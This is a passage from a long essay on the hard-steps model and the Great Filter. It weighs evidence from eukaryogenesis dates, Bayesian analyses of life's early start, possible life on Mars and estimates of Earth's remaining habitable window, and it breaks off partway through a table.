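*Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* dates the host's nucleus, internal skeleton and machinery for swallowing other cells to between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, before the mitochondrion arrived. If this is right, a shortage of oxygen in the air did not prevent most of the steps toward eukaryotic cells. It may have delayed only the last step, acquiring the mitochondrion, because the mitochondrion's main function is to use oxygen to release energy.

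*Eukaryogenesis* gives a reason to distrust these dates. When a bacterium that used oxygen moved into a host that was not adapted to it, harmful by-products would have damaged the host's genes, causing more mutations and favouring new genes for protection and repair. On a molecular clock, this burst of rapid change might look like a very long period of ordinary change, so the apparent 750 million years of preparation could have been much shorter.

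We can't tell how probable the complex cell was from whether it arose through a long series of changes or a quick merger. The series might have been very likely if each stage was useful, and the merger might have needed an extraordinary accident. Our failure to work out how it happened is also poor evidence that it was unlikely.

The lack of a second surviving origin of complex cells is somewhat better evidence that the step was improbable, because microbes have lived close together in enormous numbers ever since. Mills and colleagues reply that other complex cells may have existed and died out. The biologists Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle had suggested something similar, but they thought it "ecologically naive" to assume that the ancestors of today's complex cells had driven all the others to extinction.

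### The genetic code and language as bottlenecks

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) think the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, because each required a code and something able to read it to develop together. They argue that researchers have been looking at the wrong steps.

Genes contain instructions for making proteins. A cell needs complicated machinery, including structures called ribosomes, to carry out those instructions. But the instructions for making that machinery are also in the genes, so the cell can't build the machinery without already having it. Language has a similar problem, because a word is useful only if other people understand it, and they learn what it means by using the language.

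Prokopenko and colleagues call such a step an "algorithmic bottleneck" if it meets three conditions: symbols stand for something else, a system turns the symbols into results, and the symbols help to build or maintain that system. Mitochondria and animal bodies were important innovations, but neither introduced a new code of this kind.

They use game theory to explain why the transition might be difficult. In the stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of a stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate. A population in which 80 per cent cooperate will therefore move towards full cooperation, while one that starts at 70 per cent will move towards everyone hunting hares.

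A new code might face a similar threshold. A signal has little value until enough others can interpret it, and cheats can exploit those who cooperate. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that early life had to solve a signalling problem and a cooperation problem at once, and that failure in either would undermine the other. They compare the route to a saddle, the shape of a mountain pass. A ball rolling down a ridge towards the pass will fall off one side or the other unless it stays almost exactly on course.

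Some parts of this argument are well supported. The genetic code depends on machinery that it helps to specify, and mathematicians have found saddles and thresholds in simple games of cooperation. But it is conjecture that early molecules or early humans faced games with the right payoffs, that the combined problem left only a narrow route, and that life follows this route on very few planets. Prokopenko and colleagues say that they have not simulated how either transition happened, and they acknowledge the risk of generalising from Earth's single history. They give no estimate of how long either step should take.

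A narrow route also doesn't have to make the outcome rare. If only one group of primitive cells in a billion could develop a stable code, one might still arise quickly on a planet with a trillion such groups. To show that the early filter was large, Prokopenko and colleagues would need to estimate both the chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts.

One apparent problem is that the genetic code must be very old, since all known life shares it. One reply is that the code may have had to appear early or not at all. If early life had used RNA molecules to do most of the work in its cells, it might have become too dependent on them to develop proteins later.

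### When rates change and disasters strike

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model shows that the "early or never" idea is at least mathematically sound. They add "dead ends" to the hard-steps model, which are changes that permanently prevent intelligent life from evolving. Intelligent life can evolve on a planet only if the hard step happens before a dead end does.

In one of their examples, a hard step has an expected wait of a thousand habitable windows, while a dead end occurs after a hundredth of a window on average. With a window of 5.5 billion years, that is about 55 million years. Only about one planet in 100,000 takes the hard step first, and on those planets the step also takes about 55 million years on average. Without the dead end, about one planet in a thousand would take the step, usually much later. With the dead end, successful planets therefore take the step about fifty times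 sooner, but they are a hundred times rarer.

Disasters that undo earlier steps also favour planets where those steps came in quick succession. Suppose the model has six hard steps, and any large asteroid impact wipes out life that has not yet passed the first three. If impacts are frequent, then on planets that complete all six steps, the first three will be tightly clustered and the others spread over the remaining time. A geologist might conclude from the dates that there were only four hard steps.

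This weakens Watson's reason for counting the first protocells, chromosomes and the genetic code as one hard step. If life was not safe until it had completed all three, each could have been hard.

Disasters could also make later steps come faster. A disaster could kill every large-brained animal without killing every land animal, or kill every land animal while sparing most life in the sea. If complex life is easier to destroy, its hard steps must come closer together to succeed. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that this might apply to the last 500 million years, which saw the spread of animals, the move onto land, larger brains and language. The basic model had seemed to allow only one or two hard steps in that time.

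The chance of a step can also change with the environment. On planets where a single hard step succeeds, it is most likely to happen when its chance per year is highest. If the chance became ten times higher for the last fifth of the habitable window, the step would happen in that fifth on about 71 per cent of successful planets, compared with 20 per cent if the chance were constant. Rising oxygen could therefore make humans likely to arrive late even if human intelligence was a hard step.

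Some researchers have proposed that disasters alone explain the late arrival of intelligence. Gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from certain exploding or colliding stars, were probably more common when the galaxy was younger. If they kept destroying complex life until recently, civilisations might only now be appearing across the galaxy.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this with five fairly easy steps, each taking about a tenth of the habitable window on average. Without disasters, 97 per cent of planets completed all five. They then made the last three steps vulnerable to disasters that started out frequent and became rarer. This delayed the vulnerable steps, but the first two still happened early. On Earth, complex cells took well over a billion years to appear, although they probably evolved in water, where gamma-ray bursts would have done much less damage.

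The arrival times also varied a lot from planet to planet, so some civilisations should have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years, long enough to spread across the galaxy. And the fossil record does not show land animals repeatedly evolving large brains and then being wiped out. These are strong arguments against disasters as the whole explanation. But the slow appearance of complex cells is a weaker objection if lack of oxygen delayed them, so late oxygen combined with occasional disasters could still explain the timing.

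These additions make the hard-steps model more realistic but also harder to test. With the right pattern of disasters, the model can produce evenly spaced steps, early clusters or a final acceleration. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the dates whether the steps were hard unless they can also estimate how often disasters happened and what they destroyed.

### Looking for oxygen on other planets

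Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute by studying the air of planets around other stars. Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues on what evidence would distinguish their views. If there are no hard steps and Earth's development was typical, many older Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their air. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, there might be many planets with simple microbes but almost none with air like ours.

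Watson suggests looking for oxygen together with methane, because some planets could produce oxygen without life, for example by losing hydrogen from water into space. The two gases react with each other and disappear over time, so finding both would mean that something was constantly replacing them, which on Earth is mostly life.

A few planets with both gases would be strong evidence that photosynthesis was not a hard step. They would be weaker evidence about complex cells or intelligence, which could still be rare on planets with plenty of oxygen. Finding no such planets would be harder to interpret, because photosynthesis might be hard to evolve, life might be hard to start, or the chemistry of the planets might never let oxygen build up.

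## How improbable the past steps were

The dates of the past steps on Earth are the main evidence for how improbable they were, at least until astronomers can study the atmospheres of many distant planets. A step that took two billion years here probably doesn't typically take only ten million years. Very long typical waits are much harder to rule out, because observers can exist only where every necessary step happened before their planet became uninhabitable.

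### From dates to rates

Take a single necessary step that could have happened at any point in a window of 5 billion years, and that did happen after 2 billion. If its expected wait is β, the probability density for that date is

(1/β) e^(−2/β)

This shrinks towards zero as β grows only because the formula counts every planet, including those where the step never happened and no observers evolved. The shrinkage therefore doesn't rule out a very improbable step. To count only the planets where the step happened within the window, we have to divide by the chance of that, 1 − e^(−5/β).

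| Expected wait (Gyr) | Density, counting all planets | Density, counting only successful planets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000002 | 0.00000002 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.20 |

Both columns rule out a wait of 0.1 billion years. But after the correction, a wait of 10¹⁰ billion years fits the date as well as a wait of 2 billion years, because a very hard step, if it happens at all, can happen at any time in the window.

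Each figure in the table is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis were true. The ratio of two likelihoods is called a Bayes factor. Multiplying the odds someone gave two hypotheses before seeing the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should hold after seeing it.

A few writers reject the correction. In *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), Daniel Whitmire compares life on Earth to a person's conception. Your existence is good evidence that your parents weren't using contraception, even though you could never have observed that you didn't exist. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) builds on this argument. Whether it works depends on how one should reason from one's own existence. The estimates below all keep the correction.

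### Life's early start

People often argue that life must start easily because it started so soon on Earth. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tested this argument with a model in which life has the same chance of starting each year on a suitable planet.

Their model uses two lengths of time: the longest that life can have taken to appear, given the oldest evidence of it, and the longest it could have taken and still left time for observers to evolve by now. If life starts easily, it is almost certain to appear within the shorter time. If life hardly ever starts, on planets with observers it could have begun at any moment in the longer one. The Bayes factor in favour of an easy start is therefore about the longer time divided by the shorter.

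In the optimistic case, life took at most 0.2 billion years to appear and could have taken 3 billion, which gives a factor of 15. In the two conservative cases, it took up to 0.8 billion years out of a possible 0.9 billion, which gives a factor of only 1.1. The possible time could be that short because observers need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, or because only a young planet has the right conditions for life to begin. If life appeared within 10 million years, the factor could reach 300, but nobody has direct evidence that it began that quickly.

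A factor of 15 would persuade someone who had thought both hypotheses about equally likely. To show how much the conclusion depends on this starting point, Spiegel and Turner applied three priors to the optimistic case. A prior uniform in the rate of life's origin implied that life starts easily, and one uniform in the expected wait implied that it is rare, even before they considered the dates. The dates barely changed either conclusion. Their preferred prior, which was log-uniform, gave about a 12 per cent chance that the expected wait for life is more than a billion years.

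The 12 per cent figure depends on the longest wait the prior allowed, 1,000 Gyr. If the prior extends to 10²² Gyr, a wait so long that life would begin roughly once in the observable universe, the same formula gives about 40 per cent.

In a well-known 2002 study, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis missed this problem and concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that life starts on at least 13 per cent of suitable planets within a billion years. Spiegel and Turner traced this result to an unstated assumption that every percentage was equally likely in advance, which gives almost no weight to very small ones. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had already concluded that the early start was only weak evidence and that life might have begun just once in the history of the universe. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, likewise found that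 the existence of life on Earth, by itself, sets only a weak lower limit on how often life begins.

Earth may also be a misleading guide to other planets. If the rate at which life starts varies between planets, observers will tend to live where it is high. Life would then seem to start more easily than it does on an average planet of the same kind.

### Thirteen to one for a fast origin

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long observers take to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated this time as unknown too. The model has two random events, the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligent observers, both of which must happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Kipping then compared a "slow" origin of life with a "fast" one, in which the expected wait is much shorter than the time life took to appear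 on Earth.

The comparison favours a fast origin least when intelligence evolves slowly. If the habitable window is *L* and life appeared within a time *t*, the Bayes factor is then

*L* / (2*t*)

for any early date. Kipping's window runs from the first evidence of oceans, 4.404 Ga, to 0.9 billion years from now, so *L* is about 5.3 billion years.

| Oldest evidence of life | Date (Ga) | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
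|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Greenland stromatolites | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all life, from a molecular clock | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, added the last row after Moody and colleagues published their date for the common ancestor. Their date was the first to give odds above 10 to 1, which statisticians often call strong evidence.

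The factor of 13 comes from the timing of two events, the arrival of humans and the origin of life. Humans arrived about 83 per cent of the way through the window, which is around 1.7 times as likely with two slow steps as with one, so their timing slightly favours a slow origin of life. But a slow origin could have fallen anywhere in the 4.4 billion years before humans, and the chance that it fell in the first 0.2 billion is only about one in 22. Dividing 22 by 1.7 gives 13.

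The result does not depend much on when Earth becomes uninhabitable. If life on Earth has 1.8 billion years left, the odds rise to 15 to 1, and no end date brings them below 11 to 1. They would still be about 10 to 1 if an unknown civilisation had arisen as early as the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. They are about 9 to 1 if life began on Mars, which may have had oceans about 100 million years before Earth, and later travelled here.

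The odds depend far more on the date of the common ancestor. The formula gives less than 6 to 1 for a date of 3.94 Ga, the recent end of Moody and colleagues' more cautious range. But life must have begun some time before this ancestor, which *The unreasonable likelihood of being* describes as part of a microbial ecosystem. An origin within the first 100 million years would raise the odds to about 26 to 1.

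Kipping's model also treats everything between the first life and humans as one event. If there were several hard steps in that period, an early start would be less surprising, because all the steps would have to fit within the window. For *n* hard steps with known dates, including the origin of life, the same reasoning gives a Bayes factor of *L*/(*nt*). With five steps, the odds fall from 13:1 to about 5:1. So 13:1 is not the minimum for every possible history of life, although the early date still favours a fast origin.

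Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compared Brewer's 2008 formula with a simplified version of Kipping's. They found that the two formulas are compatible and differ only in which facts are treated as new evidence and which are assumed from the start. They also concluded that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic estimates of how common life is.

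Kipping's estimate for intelligence is much less decisive, with odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun. Unlike the comparison for life, this one needs a prior. Kipping chose a standard prior that favours probabilities near zero and near one equally, but it assigns a probability of less than one in a million to a step succeeding on fewer than one planet in a trillion. It therefore almost excludes a large early filter before any evidence is considered.

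A fast origin of life would make the past less likely to explain the silence, and a closed future more likely. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38 per cent before taking the silence into account. In their model, we are alone only if life almost never starts, and about half of their prior had life starting easily. If the early date makes a slow origin thirteen times less likely relative to a fast one, the 38 per cent falls to about 5. Let *p* be the chance that the past alone explains the silence. With *p* at 5 per cent instead of 38, an initial 1 per cent probability of a closed future would rise to about 16 per cent instead of 2.6. Hard steps after the origin of life could also explain the silence, but the ranges used in the model left little room for them.

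### A chain of steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended Spiegel and Turner's method to a whole sequence of steps. They chose the origin of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence, and treated each as a random event, as Carter did. If the gaps between steps are *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and the expected waits are β₁, β₂ and so on, the likelihood is

(1/β₁)e^(−*t*₁/β₁) × (1/β₂)e^(−*t*₂/β₂) × … / *P*(all steps happen within *L*)

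As in the single-step example, the likelihood drops sharply when an expected wait is much shorter than the gap in the record. When all the expected waits are very long, the likelihood for *n* steps levels off at *n*!/*Lⁿ*, which does not depend on the waits.

The expected wait for each step had a log-uniform prior, ranging from about 10⁻¹⁴ Gyr, roughly the time bacteria need to divide, to 10¹⁰ Gyr. The main results assume a habitable window of 5.2 billion years starting at 4.2 Ga, with life appearing at 3.8 Ga, complex cells at 1.8 Ga, sex at 1.2 Ga and intelligence today. The analysis then calculated how much of the probability lay on rates that would give a planet like Earth more than a given chance of completing every step. This chance is the past pass probability, *a*, if the model leaves out no steps.

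The table shows the share of the probability above each level, before and after they took the dates into account.

| Steps | *a* above 1% | *a* above 10⁻¹² | *a* above 10⁻²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two: life and intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Three: also complex cells | 27% → 0.22% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| Four: also sex | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

Adding a step lowers the estimated probabilities even before the dates are considered, because each added step could fail. The dates then rule out nearly all the combinations in which the steps are quick. The remaining combinations mostly involve long waits of various lengths, which fit the dates about equally well.

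The published figures for the smallest values of *a* don't fit the limit of 10¹⁰ Gyr on each step's expected wait. If two steps both have waits at that limit, about one planet in 7 × 10¹⁸ will complete them within 5.2 billion years. This is the lowest value of *a* the limit allows for two steps, so there should be no probability below 10⁻²⁴, but the published table shows 32 per cent there. With three steps, *a* can fall below 10⁻²⁴ only if all three waits are close to the limit. A rough calculation puts the probability of this at about 2 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the table.

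The published figures seem to come from a much wider range of waiting times than the paper describes. With either range, the chance of passing is probably below 1 per cent. But only the wider range supports the claim that intelligent life is probably too rare to have arisen twice in the observable universe.

The main results also date each step to its oldest evidence. This rules out a very quick origin of life, which Kipping, and Spiegel and Turner, rightly leave open. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this assumption by letting life take anywhere from zero to 0.9 billion years to arise, and complex cells a further 0.8 to 2.8 billion. For those two steps, the share above 1 per cent rose from 4.1 to 16 per cent, and the share above 10⁻¹² from 27 to 54 per cent. With these ranges, the origin of life could be common or rare, but complex cells still looked difficult.

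Better fossils would probably not show how improbable the past steps were. Even if someone found 3-billion-year-old fossils of complex cells, the model would allow an expected wait of more than a trillion years. A date alone could rule out extremely long waits only if the step came within tens of millions of years of becoming possible.

### How far the prior decides

The likelihood is flat for long waits, so the dates don't set an upper limit on the possible waits. An analyst has to choose that limit, and the estimate of how improbable the steps were depends on it.

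Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how low the upper limit on each step's expected wait would have to be for intelligent life to look reasonably likely. The table gives these limits in billions of years.

| Steps | 10% of the probability on *a* above 1% | 10% on *a* above 10% | 50% on *a* above 1% | 50% on *a* above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 63,000 | 1,300 | 63 | 16 |
| Three | 250 | 40 | 16 | 6 |
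| Four | 63 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

These numbers may also be off if the same problem affected them, but the pattern is clear. With three steps, *a* has an even chance of being above 1 per cent only if one rules out in advance any step that takes more than about 16 billion years on average, or three times the habitable window. Setting such a limit means assuming that no step was very hard, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider limits like this unrealistically low.

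One argument that evolutionary steps could take very long is that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a step needs one particular arrangement of *N* parts, each of which can be in two states, a random search has one chance in 2^*N* of finding it on each try. A protein with 300 links can take more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Even if a concentrated protein solution filled the oceans and every molecule tried a trillion shapes a second, finding one particular shape at random would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe.

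Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has favoured chains that slide easily into the right shape, so a huge number of combinations does not have to mean a long wait. Natural selection could not have guided the search before life existed, so the argument from the number of combinations is strongest for the origin of life. Complex cells may have faced a similar problem, because genetic material leaking from the captured bacterium could have disrupted the host's genes, and the host would have had to evolve defences before it died out. For language, it matters whether the necessary genetic changes were useful one at a time or only in combination, which linguists and biologists still dispute.

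This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but it doesn't justify a log-uniform prior, which gives a wait of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ Gyr exactly as much weight as one of 1 to 10 Gyr. The prior is a convenient way to express ignorance, and nobody has measured how often evolution produces steps of each difficulty.

The limit also affects how well the past steps can explain the silence. Suppose there are three steps with the dates above, no wait is longer than 10¹⁰ Gyr, and one star in a hundred has a suitable planet. A rough calculation then gives a three in four chance that the early filter is strict enough to leave us alone in the Milky Way, but only about a one in ten chance that it is strict enough to leave us alone in the visible universe, which has 10²⁰ suitable planets. If we use these chances as values of *p*, a 1 per cent probability of a closed future hardly rises if we are confident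 only that our own galaxy is silent, but it rises to about 10 per cent if we are confident that the whole visible universe is. On the published figures, *p* is at least 0.7 even for the visible universe, and the probability rises to at most 1.4 per cent.

### Late oxygen and changing rates

All these estimates assume that each step has a constant chance per year once the previous one has happened. If complex cells or humans could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, the long gaps before them are much weaker evidence of how improbable they were.

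Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of this in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 0.34 billion years ago. Each step then took less than half a billion years, so short expected waits fitted much better than before. Even so, more than 60 per cent of the probability stayed on rates that would produce intelligent life on fewer than one planet in 10¹². The doubt about the range of waits applies to this figure too, but a short gap still cannot rule out a very hard step.

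They accept that one could build a model in which every step had to come roughly when it did and most planets like Earth would produce intelligent life. But they find it simpler to suppose that the steps took so long because they were improbable. Mills and colleagues would reply that geologists have independent evidence for the delays, at least in the case of oxygen.

The percentages in the tables assume that the constant-rate model is correct, so they don't account for this disagreement. Someone who gives Mills and colleagues' account a 50% chance should apply the tables to only half of their probability. The half assigned to Mills and colleagues' account could still include a large early filter, if oxygen rarely builds up.

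The estimates also assume that our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligent life arises. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, the same model gives a high probability that the steps are easy.

### What a second origin would show

A second, independent example of a step would be much stronger evidence than a better date for the first, because the selection effect would not apply to it.

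If a step has an expected wait of β, the chance that it happens again within a further time τ is 1 − e^(−τ/β), which keeps falling as β grows. Spiegel and Turner considered life starting independently on Mars within 0.5 billion years (Gyr). The chance of this would be about one in 2,000 with an expected wait of 1,000 Gyr, and one in 20 billion with a wait of 10¹⁰ Gyr. If life did start there independently, an expected wait ten times longer would therefore be ten times less credible, and the long flat tail in the earlier calculations would disappear.

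Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left multicellular life off their list of steps that may have been improbable because biologists think it evolved more than 40 times on Earth. They would also treat the discovery of life unrelated to our common ancestor, on Earth or elsewhere, as evidence that the origin of life is less likely to have been improbable.

Mars would be a slightly weaker test than the formula implies. Spiegel and Turner assume that life had the same chance per year of starting on Earth and Mars. The two planets formed around the same star, and if something about that star's surroundings was unusually good for life, two origins in our solar system would not show that life starts easily elsewhere.

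### Why life on Mars might be bad news

Bostrom hoped for a sterile Mars because a second origin of life there would leave fewer past steps that could account for the filter. Calculations by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough idea of how much worse a Martian microbe would make our prospects look. With life, complex cells and intelligence as the three steps, they find a 70 per cent probability that *a* is below 10⁻²⁴. With only complex cells and intelligence, the probability is 39 per cent. If the origin of life turned out to be easy, *p* would therefore fall from 0.70 to 0.39, and an initial 1 per cent probability of a closed future would rise to 2.5 per cent instead of 1.4. This is a real change, but smaller than the "crushing blow" that Bostrom expected from complex fossils.

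Finding that life began independently on Mars would be far worse news if no step can have an expected wait of more than 10¹⁰ Gyr. With complex cells and intelligence as the remaining hard steps, 10²⁰ suitable planets would then produce at least 13 civilisations, and probably many more. Something else, such as a step missing from the list or a late filter, would have to explain why none of them is visible. So people who agree that life began independently on Mars could still disagree greatly about how much to worry.

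Rocks may have carried life between Earth and Mars, and the physicist Paul Davies argues in *How bio-friendly is the universe* that any traces of Martian life would very likely be a branch of Earth's life. Jupiter's moon Europa is far enough away that rocks probably haven't carried life between it and Earth.

Davies goes further in *Does life's rapid appearance imply a Martian origin?*, arguing that if the origin of life itself needed several improbable steps, it probably happened on Mars, where conditions may have become suitable earlier. The chance of completing a series of hard steps grows as the available time raised to the power of the number of steps. If Mars had twice as long as Earth before life appeared here, and life needed five hard chemical steps, Mars would have been 32 times as likely to complete them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a much smaller effect in their model,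 where moving the start of the window from 3.8 to 4.4 Ga improves the fit by a factor of only two to seven. But they too predict that any life on Mars would have begun very early and would share an ancestor with life on Earth.

Finding life on Mars could therefore be consistent with a universe where life is extremely rare. To challenge that view, scientists would need to show that the Martian organisms were unrelated to us, for example by finding that they used a different genetic code. Living microbes might provide such evidence, but mineral patterns in an ancient rock would help much less because they preserve no genes.

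### Current candidates

In September 2025 NASA announced that the Perseverance rover had found a potential biosignature in a sample from a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. The sample contains mineral patterns that living things might have produced. According to Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample from a Mars* (2026), this is one of the strongest potential biosignatures yet found on Mars, but NASA did not claim to have detected life. The rock lies in a dried-up river valley and contains organic carbon, along with signs of chemical reactions that could have supplied microbes with energy.

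Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) describes the feature as tiny "leopard spots" of minerals mixed with the organic carbon. On Earth, microbes can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter, but scientists have not ruled out chemistry without life. The organic detections that Gohd reported in June 2026 do not settle whether life made the spots.

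For now, Perseverance's results should barely change anyone's estimate of the filter. Someone who gave a 20 per cent chance that microbes made the spots, and a 10 per cent chance that such microbes were unrelated to us, would put the chance of a second origin of life at only 2 per cent.

A planet around another star would be a better place to find an independent origin of life. Davies considers the chance negligible that a rock from Earth or Mars would reach an Earth-like planet in another system. Kipping estimated that an object from another star hits Earth about once every 200 million years. At that rate, almost every such object would have to carry life for these impacts to explain why life appeared early on Earth.

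The best-known claim so far of possible signs of life on a planet outside the solar system concerns K2-18b. In 2025 a team led by the astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulphide in its atmosphere, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things. Other astronomers reanalysed the observations and did not find convincing evidence of the gas. Even if its presence were confirmed, chemists would have to rule out other sources, since it can also form without life.

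The number of planets astronomers had to search before finding life would also matter. Finding it on one of the first ten suitable planets would suggest that life starts easily. If only one suitable planet in a million had life, the origin of life could still account for about six of the roughly twenty orders of magnitude that the filter must cover in the visible universe.

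## How the length of the habitable window changes the result

Most of the estimates so far assume that Earth will stay fit for complex life for about another billion years. Some recent climate models nearly double that figure. If they are right, humans arrived earlier in the habitable period than it seemed, and the best guess for the number of hard steps falls by about half. The longer window has much less effect on estimates of how hard those steps were.

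### What will close the window

The sun grows brighter as it ages because fusing hydrogen makes its core denser, and a denser core fuses hydrogen faster. Earth will receive about 9 per cent more sunlight in a billion years and 20 per cent more in two billion.

Rock weathering should offset part of this. Carbon dioxide from the air dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rocks. Rivers wash the products into the sea, where shell-building organisms turn them into carbonate. Plate movements carry the carbonate into the mantle, and volcanoes eventually return the carbon to the air. Rocks weather faster in a warmer climate, so a brighter sun should lead to less carbon dioxide in the air and a weaker greenhouse effect. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) puts the response time of this cycle at about half a million years, which is much faster than the sun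 brightens.

Land plants could then die in either of two ways. If weathering responds strongly to heat, the climate stays mild but the air runs short of carbon dioxide. If it responds weakly, enough carbon dioxide remains but the plants overheat. Most plants use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which early studies assumed would fail below about 150 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with more than 400 ppm in today's air. Maize, sugar cane and other C4 plants concentrate the gas inside their cells and can live on 10 ppm or less.

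Without enough photosynthesis, the air would also lose its oxygen. The oceans would probably disappear last. At an average surface temperature of around 77°C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape into space. Alternatively, the oceans could disappear faster through a runaway greenhouse, in which water vapour traps heat and causes more evaporation.

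*The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) points out that, by most estimates, the biosphere will end before Earth loses its water. Falling oxygen might slow the loss of water, because less oxygen would mean less ozone, the air at high altitude would be colder, and less hydrogen would rise high enough to escape.

Some microbes might survive near the poles and on mountains for up to 2.8 billion years. But in the hard-steps model, the window closes when a species like ours could no longer evolve, which would happen much sooner.

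### From a hundred million years to nearly two billion

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated that carbon dioxide would fall too low for C3 plants in 100 million years, which they took as the end of the biosphere. Ten years later, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out that C4 plants could survive at lower levels. They estimated that C4 plants would run out of usable carbon dioxide in 0.9 billion years, or that the planet would become too hot for plants in 1.5 billion. Most later studies gave estimates between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years.

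In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) argued that these studies had underestimated how well plants tolerate low carbon dioxide and heat. Several C4 species can live on less than 3 ppm of carbon dioxide. One grass that grows beside hot springs can survive for weeks with its roots at 65°C for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a virus-infected fungus.

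Graham and colleagues also used recent data suggesting that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In their model, carbon dioxide falls at first and plants grow less. Plant roots then put less carbon dioxide into the soil, so weathering slows, and carbon dioxide in the air stops falling and even rises for a while. Plants survive until the heat kills them, 1.6 billion years from now if they can stand 50°C and 1.86 billion if they can stand 65°C. But one recent study of clays supports a strong response to temperature. With the strongest response Graham and colleagues tried, plants run out of carbon dioxide in about half a billion years.

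The 2024 model left out weathering on the sea floor. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, 2025) found that it could shorten the future of land plants by about 0.3 billion years and make starvation the cause of death again. They also let volcanic activity vary at random. Fewer than 1 per cent of their simulations ended within 0.8 billion years when the variations were small, but 84 per cent did when the variations were ten times larger.

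Zhu and colleagues put the chance of less than a billion years at below 50 per cent for variations like those of the last billion years, which lie between these two cases. This is less reassuring than their title suggests. But large variations often shut volcanoes down almost completely in their model, which may not be realistic.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, which can represent clouds, winds and ice in more detail than the simpler models behind most earlier estimates. Their 29 simulations suggest that those simpler models overestimated how much a brighter sun would warm the planet. They then considered two extremes. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level, Earth becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion. If weathering instead keeps the temperature at today's level, carbon dioxide falls below 10 ppm in 1.35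 billion years and below 1 ppm in 1.84 billion. They chose 1 ppm because cacti and similar plants can recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out, but this limit is tentative because few experiments have tested how little these plants can live on.

Three-dimensional models also differ from one another. In a 2013 model by Jérémy Leconte and colleagues, a runaway greenhouse begins in 1.1 billion years. In an earlier version of the model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf used, Earth avoids one for about 2.2 billion years.

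Oxygen may set a tighter limit for animals. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times, from 600 million years ago to the present. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with a planet like today's and continued them into the future. Oxygen fell to a tenth of its present level after about 1.05 billion years and to a hundredth after 1.08 billion, give or take about 0.15 billion. When they kept the sun's brightness constant, oxygen showed no long-term fall.

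Humans need more than half of today's oxygen, so on these figures the air would become unfit for us before the last plants died. But Ozaki and Reinhard assumed that weathering responds strongly to temperature, an assumption that Graham and colleagues dispute. If the response is weak, the oxygen should last longer too. Until someone tests this, about a billion years is still a reasonable figure for large animals, and 1.86 billion is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

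### How many hard steps each estimate implies

In the hard-steps model, the best guess for *n*, the number of hard steps, is the time since the habitable window opened divided by the time left in it. The table starts the window 4.2 billion years ago, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do. The last column applies Waltham's test, which rules out any value of *n* that would make our date of arrival unusual at the one-in-twenty level.

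| Source of estimate | Time left (Gyr) | Best guess for *n* | Values that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield: C3 plants starve | 0.1 | 42 | 2 to 156 |
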